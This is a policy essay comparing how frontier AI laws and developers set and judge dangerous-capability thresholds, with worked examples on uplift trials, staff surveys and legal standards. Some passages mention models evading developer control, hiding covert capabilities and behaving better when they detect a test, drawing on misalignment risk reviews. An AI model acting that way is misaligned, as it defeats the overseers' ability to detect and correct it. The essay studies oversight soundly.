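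In a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the AI Act's articles, the European Union explains that a model qualifies if its measured abilities match or exceed those of the leading general-purpose models. The threshold therefore rises as the most advanced models improve. Read strictly, this definition is narrow because it gives no margin for models slightly behind the best, whereas the definition in *Frontier AI Auditing* includes models up to a year behind. The recital also does not specify what "match" means when one model leads at coding and another at biology.

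The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. This compute threshold makes the rule easier to apply, but it covers many more models than the recital's wording suggests. A model trained with 1.5×10^25 FLOP could be well behind the leading models and still be presumed to match them.

The presumption mainly puts the burden of making the case on the provider of a model above the threshold. Article 52 lets the provider argue that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks, and the European Commission decides whether the argument is good enough. So a provider whose model is presumed to be highly *capable* has to argue about *risk*. A company would need quite different evidence for a powerful model than for a weaker one.

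The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent "capabilities or an impact", either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for the decision, including the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. The recital calls for an "overall assessment" of these criteria, so the Commission decides how to weigh a poor benchmark score against a very large number of users. Under the recital, a model's reach in the European market is also a reason for concern in its own right, so a model of ordinary ability could qualify because many businesses depend on it.

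LawAI notes that under Executive Order 14110's interim rule, passing the general compute threshold was both necessary and sufficient for a general-purpose model to be covered, whereas under the EU's rule it is sufficient but not necessary. If a third company trained a model on Model A's output, used 6×10^24 FLOP by the EU's count, and matched Model A, the model would have fallen outside both the order's general threshold and the final version of SB 1047. The EU's rule could cover it if someone evaluated the model and showed that it belonged with the most advanced models.

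According to the recital, people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market, and a provider whose model the Commission has designated can give reasons for a reassessment. New evidence can thus change a model's status in either direction, which a fixed count of training FLOP does not allow.

### Laws that let developers name the thresholds

After the veto, California's legislators passed a lighter bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The law uses compute and revenue to determine which companies it covers, and the larger companies set their own capability thresholds.

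An earlier draft of the bill gave capability a clearer role. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), which analyzes the July version, lists four "dangerous capabilities": giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; conducting or assisting in a cyberattack; committing certain serious crimes with limited human intervention; and evading the control of the model's developer or user. The draft defined a "catastrophic risk" as a risk of mass harm from an incident involving one of these capabilities.

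By September the drafters had made that list part of the definition of catastrophic risk. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes this as one of several changes that narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns. Catastrophic risk now means a foreseeable and material risk that, in a single incident, a developer's model will do one of the listed things and thereby materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

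In July, someone could apply the test by examining only the model, to see whether it could give expert-level help with a weapon. After September, they had to determine whether the model's development, storage, use or release created a foreseeable risk of harm on that scale. If Company A lets only three vetted laboratories use Model A, the model may meet the first test but not the second.

The rewording also dropped one of the abilities. Under the July draft, a model had a dangerous capability if it could help a person carry out a cyberattack. The September text counts a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. If Model A can coach a criminal through breaking into a power company's network but cannot do it alone, it meets the July test but not the September definition of a cyberattack.

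The July draft would also have let the Attorney General redefine which developers the law covered, preferring definitions that were simple, verifiable by outsiders and usable by companies before training. Training compute meets those criteria much better than capability does. If the Attorney General found that developers with few resources, or ones far behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, the draft allowed the Attorney General only to report this to the legislature, not to extend the law to cover them. A small Company B would therefore have stayed outside the law even after the Attorney General had identified the danger.

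Capability findings from covered companies are hard to compare because each company chooses its own thresholds. One company could set its biological threshold at a model that guides a complete novice through making a pathogen. Another could set it at a model that saves a trained biologist a few weeks. Both could publish their thresholds, test against them honestly and comply with SB 53, yet the same model could trigger safeguards at the second company and not at the first. A regulator can check whether each company kept its commitments, but the law sets no common capability level for judging the thresholds.

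New York and Illinois have also passed frontier laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that both states, like California, rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York uses California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Such a threshold can miss some risky models, and the findings of a frontier-model bill in the Illinois General Assembly acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may warrant further legislation.

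#### The federal FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a similar bill that Representative Jay Obernolte proposed in July 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning and other later training. It then sorts these developers by money over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development |
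|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

Large developers would publish a framework that identifies the thresholds they use to judge whether a model "has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk". As in California, developers would choose these thresholds themselves. The official in charge could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even though efficiency gains are a reason to lower it.

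The federal bill's definition of catastrophic risk closely follows SB 53's, with two differences that matter for testing. It adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons, so it could cover the coaching that California's definition of a cyberattack leaves out. It also replaces "expert-level assistance" with assistance that is "not publicly available", so testers would compare the model's help with what a person could find without the model, rather than with an expert's help. A model that gives amateurish advice on nerve agents would meet only the federal description if that advice were unavailable elsewhere.

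For very large developers, licensed outside verifiers would also assess whether the company's precautions were adequate, which the bill defines as ensuring that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier who had established that Model A could help build a cyber weapon would still need to estimate how likely and how bad an attack would be, the kind of risk estimate that Koessler and colleagues distrust. The verifier would then have to estimate the model's benefits and weigh them against that risk.

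### California's bills of December 2026

On 7 December 2026, eleven months after SB 53 took effect, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would strengthen that law. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *RTFB* (2026) that the bill lowers the compute threshold tenfold, to 10^25 FLOP. Model B would be covered in California for the first time. Epoch AI's best guess is that a tenfold cut offsets one year of efficiency gains.

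The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) says the strictest requirements would apply to companies spending more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. Developers would have to assess their frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them, and state-assigned evaluators would work inside the larger companies. SB 53 requires the larger companies to describe how they assess such risks, while AB 1 would require the assessment itself.

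Mowshowitz discusses "dangerous capability" and "catastrophic risk" in AB 1 under separate headings. SB 53's drafters dropped that distinction in 2025. AB 1 would also treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, as a catastrophic risk. To test for it, evaluators would have to examine how a company uses its model as well as what the model does in a test, because the danger depends on how much the model speeds up the company's own research.

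#### A limit on the growth of capability

Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, introduced the same day, goes further than any of the other texts because it would slow AI development directly. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, describe two mechanisms. Both would start in April 2027 and apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past year.

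The first is a cap on the share of its computing power a company may use for frontier AI research and development. The second is a waiting period. For a set time after last changing a model's weights, the parameters fixed by training, a company could not use the model to automate its frontier research, though it could still sell access to the model, evaluate it, train it further or use it for safety and security work. The bill leaves both the percentage and the length of the wait blank for now.

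To enforce the two mechanisms, an inspector would need records of computer use and the date of the last change to the weights, but no measurement of capability. Both mechanisms depend on a compute threshold to identify the models that matter, which Lifland and colleagues see as one of the bill's two main weaknesses. Because models below 10^25 FLOP are exempt from the waiting period, a company could do its research with a new small model that is better than the older, larger models it is allowed to use. At the same rate of 10× a year, a new model just under 10^25 FLOP would match one that used 3.2×10^25 FLOP six months earlier. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption. They also warn that companies could count their operations in whatever way makes their research share look smallest.

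From July 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services could limit the rate of AI progress in other ways. Mowshowitz reads the bill as allowing "full speed limits and even absolute limits on capability advancement". An absolute limit works like an ordinary capability threshold, with officials choosing a level that companies may not exceed. A speed limit also depends on how officials measure the size of each gain. Suppose that a company's best models score 10, 20 and 40 in three successive years, and the state allows a gain of 15 points a year. The first gain, of 10 points, is legal, but the second, of 20, is not. If the state instead allows one doubling a year, both gains are legal. The two scales rank the models in the same order, so they could support the same absolute limit, but progress is speeding up on the first scale and steady on the second.

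Companies would supply much of the evidence themselves by reporting their models' capabilities, their use of computing power and the results of surveys asking employees how much AI speeds up their work. According to Lifland and colleagues, independent verification of these reports would become compulsory only in October 2028, fifteen months after the state gained its power to limit progress.

Federal law could override either bill. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan discussion draft, not yet introduced in Congress, that would block for three years state laws specifically regulating the development of AI models.

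| Law or bill | What decides coverage | Role of capability | Who judges capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Dangerous performance; as a stand-in, 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for biological data | Main definition, with compute used until officials wrote technical conditions | Nobody under the stand-in |
| SB 1047, May 2024 | 10^26 FLOP, or similar expected performance | Widens coverage | Developer, by what it could reasonably expect |
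| SB 1047, final (vetoed) | 10^26 FLOP and a cost above $100 million | Developer must assess whether the model could cause critical harm | Developer, with test records that others can replicate |
| EU AI Act | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP; or designation | Part of the coverage rule | Provider and European Commission |
| SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Thresholds in the company's own framework | Developer |
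| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10^26 FLOP, then revenue and spending | Thresholds in the company's own framework | Developer; licensed verifiers review the largest |
| AB 1 (bill) | 10^25 FLOP; more duties above $100 million a year in research spending | Part of the risk assessment before internal use and release | Developer, with state-assigned evaluators at larger companies |
| SB 27 (bill) | 10^25 FLOP and $1 billion a year in research spending | Companies report it; the state could limit its growth | Developer reports; Office of Emergency Services sets any limit |

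## How developers reach a capability finding, and where judgement enters

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act leave developers to choose a capability threshold and judge whether a model has reached it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were doing both voluntarily before any law required it. Each company starts from a harm it fears and ends with a conclusion, such as that it can or can't rule out the relevant capability.

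| Stage | What the company does | Where two competent teams could differ |
|---|---|---|
| Feared harm | Describes who might attack, and how | Whether to worry more about many novices or a few trained biologists |
| Threshold | States in words how much help would matter | What counts as "significant" help, and compared with what |
| Tasks | Chooses tests to stand for that help | Whether good written answers are evidence of skill in a laboratory |
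| Elicitation | Tries to get the model's best performance | Which tools to provide, and when to stop trying |
| Scores | Marks the results | How to mark open-ended work |
| Cut-off | Picks the score that would cause concern | How much margin to leave for error |
| Conclusion | Weighs all the results together | What to do when they conflict |

### One threshold in three wordings

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for help with biological weapons. Anthropic's 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* set it at a model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain such weapons and use them. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, as *AI and Biological Risk* explains, and help for novices falls under High. The OpenAI wording below comes from its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, and the Google DeepMind wording comes from its Frontier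 Safety Framework of September 2025.

| Company | Who gets the help | How much help counts | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Enough to "significantly help" | Not stated in the threshold |
| OpenAI | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful" help that enables them to create a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
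| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | The company's own reference scenarios |

Suppose Model A can guide a science graduate through a difficult procedure, but a free model from 2024 can do it equally well. Under OpenAI's wording, Model A's help counts, because the comparison is with the tools of 2021. A team that compared Model A with today's free tools would conclude that it adds nothing. Each new public model raises the baseline for this second comparison, so a series of models could become steadily more dangerous even though each adds little to the one before.

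Google DeepMind's wording bases the threshold partly on risk, because it also requires a team to estimate expected harm. To do that, the team must judge how many people would try to misuse the model and how often they would succeed.

Companies also revise their wording. According to the investor site Webull, Anthropic's August 2026 account of the threshold refers to significant help for "relevant threat actors", which doesn't specify how skilled those actors are. Anthropic (2026) also records in its log of changes that it revised a separate threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, so that it more closely matched the threat the company had in mind. Such a revision may well be an improvement, but a finding made under the old wording can't be compared directly with one made under the new.

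### Choosing tasks and drawing out performance

In its October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic was unusually frank about the middle stages. It had replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy because it thought the new ones better tested work that takes an expert two to eight hours. Some of its evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best, or having it reason step by step before answering. Anthropic judged the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models to be low, though another team might have rerun the tests before reaching that conclusion.

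The policy had also required a safety margin, so that testing would give warning before a roughly sixfold scale-up took a model over the threshold. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed its evaluations to establish that margin. Although the policy put a number on the margin, Anthropic explained that existing techniques could not predict it with confidence, and that it had used observation and rough predictions instead.

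### How an uplift trial works

Multiple-choice questions can test a model's knowledge of biology, but the thresholds are about what a person can do with the model's help, which an uplift trial measures directly. Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers of concern, randomly assign them to work with or without the model, and give everyone the same task. If a share p₁ of those with the model succeeds and a share p₀ of those without it, the uplift is the difference, p₁ − p₀, or the ratio, p₁/p₀.

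Anthropic ran a trial of this kind before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to the model's system card, the company's published account of its tests, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Plans from the internet-only group scored 25% on average and plans written with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, each give or take 13 points.

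The difference is 38 points. If the two margins of error are independent, the margin on the difference is √(13² + 13²), or about 18 points, so the model clearly helped people write better plans. The ratio is about 2.5 but much less certain. Taking the two averages at opposite ends of their margins gives ratios from 1.3 (50/38) to 6.3 (76/12). If a company states its cut-off as a multiple, such as "three times better than the internet", the model could be above or below it.

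Someone with a better plan for a weapon may still be unable to build it. In mid-2025 the research group Active Site ran a trial in which 153 novices attempted harmless laboratory tasks that together stood in for the skills of concern. Its paper, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), found that 5.2% of those with AI models (about four people) completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone (about five).

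The uncertainty is large because so few people finished. For two groups of sizes n₁ and n₀, the standard error of the difference is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ ).

With about 76 people in each group, this comes to 3.8 points, which puts the difference somewhere between −9 and +6 points. At the top of that range, AI help would nearly double the completion rate. Active Site also pooled results across the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

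Two teams could disagree about whether this result rules the capability out. One could point out that the models made no detectable difference to the outcome that mattered. The other could answer that the trial was too small to detect a doubling, and that the AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The second team would also ask about newer models, since a laboratory trial takes months and the models in this one were from mid-2025. I doubt a bigger trial would end the argument, because they may still disagree about how much uplift is too much.

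### When a company can't rule the capability out

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, including stronger protection against theft and filters against help with weapons, because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. It had not established that the model had crossed it, but it had been able to rule this out for every earlier model. Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, kept the existing safeguards. In the planning trial, people using Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, give or take 11 points, so the ranges for the two models overlapped slightly. Anthropic also had other test results, but it still had to decide where between two similar models the doubt became serious.

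The policy made that decision easier by putting the burden of proof on the claim that a model was safe. A model could keep the existing safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The burden of proof can determine whether a company adds safeguards, even when the evidence and the experts' opinion of it stay the same. Suppose Company A's experts finish testing Model A and think there is a 30% chance that it has crossed the line. The company would add no safeguards if its rule were to add them once a crossing is more likely than not, but it would have to add them if its rule were to do so unless the chance is below 5%.

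OpenAI has made similar decisions. In February 2025 it wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but it did not treat its deep research system as High capability. In July it treated ChatGPT agent as High, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition. It took the same approach to cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

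By August 2026, Webull reports, Anthropic was acting as though its models had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. In remarks that appear in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, attributed the company's strong biological safeguards to concerning results in uplift trials and to misuse attempts it had seen and blocked. Acting as though a threshold has been crossed works well in a voluntary policy, because the company can protect the public without settling a hard scientific question. A law would have to specify whether acting this way counts as a capability finding. If it doesn't, a company could later drop the safeguards without having to show that the model was safe.

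A developer that reaches a cautious finding may still not act cautiously. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap, from May 2025 to April 2026, in the filters that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4.

### Asking the staff

Anthropic's threshold for AI research has been harder to test than the biological one. From March 2025 its lower level was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. The company used research tasks as tests, but according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the best of them have saturated, meaning models now score too high for the tests to distinguish between them. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but conceded that ruling it out took assessments "more subjective than we would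 like".

One of those assessments was a survey of Anthropic's own staff. In late 2025, Anthropic asked 18 employees who used Claude Opus 4.5 heavily whether it met the threshold, and none thought it did. For Claude Opus 4.6, it reported that none of 16 employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. The same employees estimated that the model had raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. In April 2026, one of 18 employees surveyed about Claude Mythos Preview thought the company already had such a replacement, and four thought it had an even chance of having one after three months' work on the tools.

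Anthropic suspected that further discussion with the respondents would have lowered those last numbers, as it had for the previous model. That may be right, since people often misread survey questions. But if a company follows up only with the people who said yes, the number of yes answers can fall but not rise.

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed how Anthropic used its survey in a February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, and criticised its small sample, the framing of its questions and the lack of finer-grained answers. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

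The missing answer makes little difference. If 16 randomly chosen researchers all say no, the share of all researchers who would say yes could still be as high as 17% at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/16)). With 15 answers, it could be 18%. A bigger problem is that researchers can all agree and still be wrong. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced software developers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. Today's tools are far better, but that doesn't make people better at judging their effect.

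METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's risk report alone. It agreed because of evidence from after the model's release, including its own evaluations and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* also drew on material that Anthropic had not published.

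### A factor of two

By then Anthropic had changed the threshold. Version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, described AI that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Readers could take that to mean doubling either the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities or researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant the overall rate of progress. The choice matters because at least half of the staff surveyed about Claude Opus 4.6 estimated that they were already twice as productive.

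In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

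METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both organisations had seen much the same evidence, but they disagreed about whether a number very close to the threshold was above or below it.

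METR also made its own estimate of the speed-up. Using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, it found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. After considering other evidence too, most of the METR team settled on about two, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

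METR estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October, but called this estimate subjective. If the overall rate doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the rate by a factor of only 1.8. Someone applying a threshold of two would have to choose between the two figures. They would also have to choose a baseline, because METR compared recent progress with March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy had referred to 2018–2024.

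Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls on the company's chat system that they were about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even accurate answers about personal speed would be poor evidence of the whole company's speed, because an engineer who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for a training run.

### What METR accepted in October 2026

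A few weeks earlier, METR had reviewed a different part of the same August report, which covered misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". According to Webull, Anthropic thought its existing arguments would probably still support "very low" but chose the more cautious rating because of uncertainty, partly after disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

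In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave a best guess that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train good behaviour, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also came to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

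This review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to the company's comments.

Agreement that a model is safe provides much weaker reassurance when the main reason is that the model isn't capable enough to do great harm. That reassurance lasts only until a more capable model arrives, so developers need to notice when that happens. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the limitations of its argument, that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

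The report's argument also shows how much a rating depends on judgement. Anthropic argues that severe, pervasive misalignment that it has failed to notice is "very unlikely". It supports this with four claims, two concluding that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Four moderate arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent, but they add up to much less if they share a weakness, such as models behaving better when they detect a test. Readers have to judge how independent the arguments are before accepting the conclusion.

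### Why anyone would keep the judgement

Experts can use evidence that no test designer planned for, which a company bound to a fixed list of tests and a pass mark could ignore. METR's conclusion in May rested partly on the absence of any public report of Claude Opus 4.6 automating a field of research. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating after learning how models had behaved in evaluations meant to measure something else.

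Fixed tests also become less useful over time. If Anthropic had kept the autonomy tasks in its first policy, it would have followed the rule more closely but, in its own view, learned less. Its research tests later saturated, and a rule based on them would then have either classified every new model as dangerous or been no help in identifying which ones were. It takes expertise to recognise when a test has stopped working.

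The better objection is that outsiders often can't check the experts' reasoning. Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, makes this case in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra thinks calls for independent verification are premature because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. The essay argues that investigators should instead publish as much of their evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust the investigators not to lie, but could form their own view on the difficult scientific questions.

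METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Anthropic was concerned that the details could help other developers go faster. That is a legitimate worry, particularly for anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too quickly, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement where experts could disagree.

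How much this matters depends partly on which way the judgement goes. When Anthropic added costly safeguards that it might not have needed, outsiders had little reason to suspect its motives. A company that declares a threshold uncrossed, and so avoids a cost, needs to show more of its evidence. It could also commit, before testing, to the result that would change its mind. It would have to commit to a method of calculation as well as a number, because METR's estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 on the same scores.

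## Whose judgement counts in law

When experts disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, as Anthropic and METR did, legislators have to decide whose answer counts. Suppose they want stronger safeguards on any publicly available model that can break into a protected network. They could make the duty apply if:

- the developer believes that its model can do this (the belief wording)
- a reasonable developer would have found that it can (the reasonable-developer wording)
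- a regulator determines that it can (the regulator wording)
- the model reaches the pass mark on a test named in the law (the fixed-test wording).

Company B finishes training Model B on 10 January, tests it for an afternoon without tools, finds nothing and releases it on 1 March. On 1 June, outside researchers report that the model broke into a copy of a bank's protected network when they gave it standard hacking tools and 100 attempts at each task. The regulator issues a determination on 1 September. The test named in the law is 100 hacking tasks without tools, with a pass mark of 60, and Model B scores 52.

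| Wording | Is Company B in breach from March to May? | From June onwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | No, if it sincerely thought the model couldn't do it | Only once it accepts the researchers' finding |
| Reasonable developer | Yes, if a reasonable developer would have tested with tools | Yes |
| Regulator | No | From 1 September |
| Fixed test | No | No, until someone changes the test |

Under the belief wording, Company B could read the report, sincerely decide that the researchers were wrong, and carry on. Under the regulator wording, nobody would have a duty to act for three months, even though anyone could read about the danger. Legislators could backdate the determination to the day of release, but Company B would then face a penalty for failing to predict an official's decision.

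Only the reasonable-developer wording could put Company B in breach before June, and whether it does depends on what competent testers were doing in February. Company B was probably in breach if those testers routinely used tools, but probably not if the researchers relied on a technique invented in May.

The fixed test gives the clearest answer, but in this case the answer is wrong. It could also err the other way, by requiring safeguards for a model that scores 61 but can't break into any real network.

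### Why negligence ignores what a person believed

English judges had to decide in *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837) whether to judge a defendant by his own belief or by what was reasonable. Menlove had stacked hay near the edge of his land. Damp hay heats up as it rots, and over five weeks he was warned several times that the stack could catch fire. He replied that "he would chance it", according to H2O's casebook entry *Vaughan v. Menlove*. He built a sort of chimney into the stack as a precaution, but the hay still caught fire, and the fire destroyed two of his neighbour's cottages.

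Menlove's lawyers argued that the jury should have considered only whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgement. If he had, they said, he should not have to pay for "the misfortune of not possessing the highest order of intelligence". The court rejected this test. Chief Justice Tindal said it would draw "so vague a line as to afford no rule at all", because people's judgement varies as much as the length of their feet. The court held that the jury was right to compare Menlove with a man of ordinary prudence. The case is often credited with inventing this comparison, though earlier courts had used it. *Vaughan v. Menlove*, a set of university lecture notes, adds that the law may hold people to this standard even if they cannot meet it.

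Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, defended an objective standard in lectures published in 1881. He argued that courts cannot measure each person's abilities, and that a clumsy man's accidents hurt his neighbours as much as a careless man's. Holmes made exceptions for young children and for limitations that anyone can recognise, such as blindness. A company with no security experts is more like the clumsy man than like a child or a blind person, because it can hire testers or delay the release.

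Belief is even harder to establish for a company than for a person, because a company's employees may believe different things. If a duty depended on what the developer believed, a court would have to decide whether the one Anthropic employee who thought Claude Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher spoke for the company.

The reasonable-developer wording has its own weakness. The judges in Menlove's case could treat it as well known that badly stacked hay catches fire, but methods for testing AI models change within months, and few people outside the industry know them. A court hearing Company B's case in 2029 would need experts to reconstruct what a competent tester would have done in February 2026, and those experts might disagree.

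### Rules fixed in advance and standards filled in later

Lawyers call a command a rule if its content is settled before people act, and a standard if a court or official supplies much of the content afterwards. A fixed test is a rule, and "what a reasonable developer would have found" is a standard. Wording that relies on a regulator's judgement could be either, depending on whether officials publish their test in advance or decide case by case. A rule can be as short as a one-line compute threshold or as long as a 200-page testing protocol.

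Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared the costs. Rules typically cost more to create, while standards tend to cost more for people to interpret and for courts to apply. Suppose a rule costs R to create and r each time someone applies it to a model, while a standard costs S and s. For n models, the rule is cheaper if

R + nr < S + ns, or n > (R − S)/(s − r).

The short life of AI benchmarks is an argument against writing them into law, because the cost of developing a test is then spread over fewer models. As an invented example, suppose a regulator spends $20 million developing a hacking test for a rule, and running the test costs $0.5 million per model. Drafting a reasonable-developer standard instead costs $1 million, but developers then spend $2 million per model on lawyers and experts to work out what it requires. The rule is cheaper if it applies to at least 13 models.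 If developers release 20 models a year and the test lasts a year, the rule costs $30 million in total and the standard $41 million. If models outgrow the test in six months, it covers only ten models, and the rule costs $25 million and the standard $21 million.

Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to act as the law intends if they can find out cheaply what it requires. That favours rules, particularly for small developers. A company that can't afford the $2 million may guess in its own favour.

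*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies the same distinction between broad principles and specific rules to advanced AI. It finds that specific rules are easier to enforce but can quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking. It recommends starting mostly with broad principles, having regulators and outside experts watch closely how developers comply, and probably adding more rules over time. Holmes saw the law of accidents develop this way, with courts and legislatures continually replacing the general duty of care with particular instructions, such as which side of the road to use.

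The advice depends on assumptions that Schuett and colleagues list, including that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and that frontier developers can cope with uncertainty. The second assumption is reasonable for a company that spends billions on research, but it becomes less reasonable as training gets cheaper and small firms reach the same capabilities. This might be a reason to write rules sooner than Schuett and colleagues suggest.

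### The reward for not looking

Under the belief wording, Company B has a financial incentive not to find out whether its model has the capability. Suppose that testing costs T, safeguards cost S (including lost sales), and the model has the capability with probability p. If Company B tests, it expects to spend T + pS. If it doesn't, it never forms the belief and spends nothing, so it would avoid testing even if testing were free. A weak test may be even better for the company, because an afternoon of testing without alarming results helps to show that it sincerely believed the model lacked the capability.

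The reasonable-developer wording changes this calculation. Let F be the penalty, and q the chance that someone discovers the capability later and proves a breach. A company that doesn't test now expects to pay pqF, so testing is worthwhile if

T + pS < pqF, or F > (S + T/p)/q.

With T = $2 million, S = $40 million, p = 20% and q = 50%, the penalty must exceed $100 million. Few penalties in the Californian bills came close. The June 2024 text of SB 1047 capped the fine for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $10 million for a $100 million training run. SB 53's maximum civil penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million before the bill passed, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Companies also worry about lawsuits, their reputations and the harm itself, and the leading developers test without any such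 penalty. The formula therefore fits a small developer with little reputation to lose better than it fits Anthropic or OpenAI.

The most direct remedy is a separate duty to test. A company that skips the tests then breaches that duty whether or not its model turns out to be dangerous. But every developer the duty covers has to pay for tests, including those with harmless models. The law also has to specify how thorough the tests must be. Otherwise, a developer could comply by testing its model for a single afternoon without giving it any tools.

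Legislators can also write that the duty applies if the developer "knew or should have known" about the capability. This combines the belief and reasonable-developer wordings, so ignorance is an excuse only if it was reasonable. Judges know the phrase well, but it creates uncertainty for developers. Hindsight makes this worse, because after a successful attack a jury may find it hard to believe that the danger wasn't obvious beforehand.

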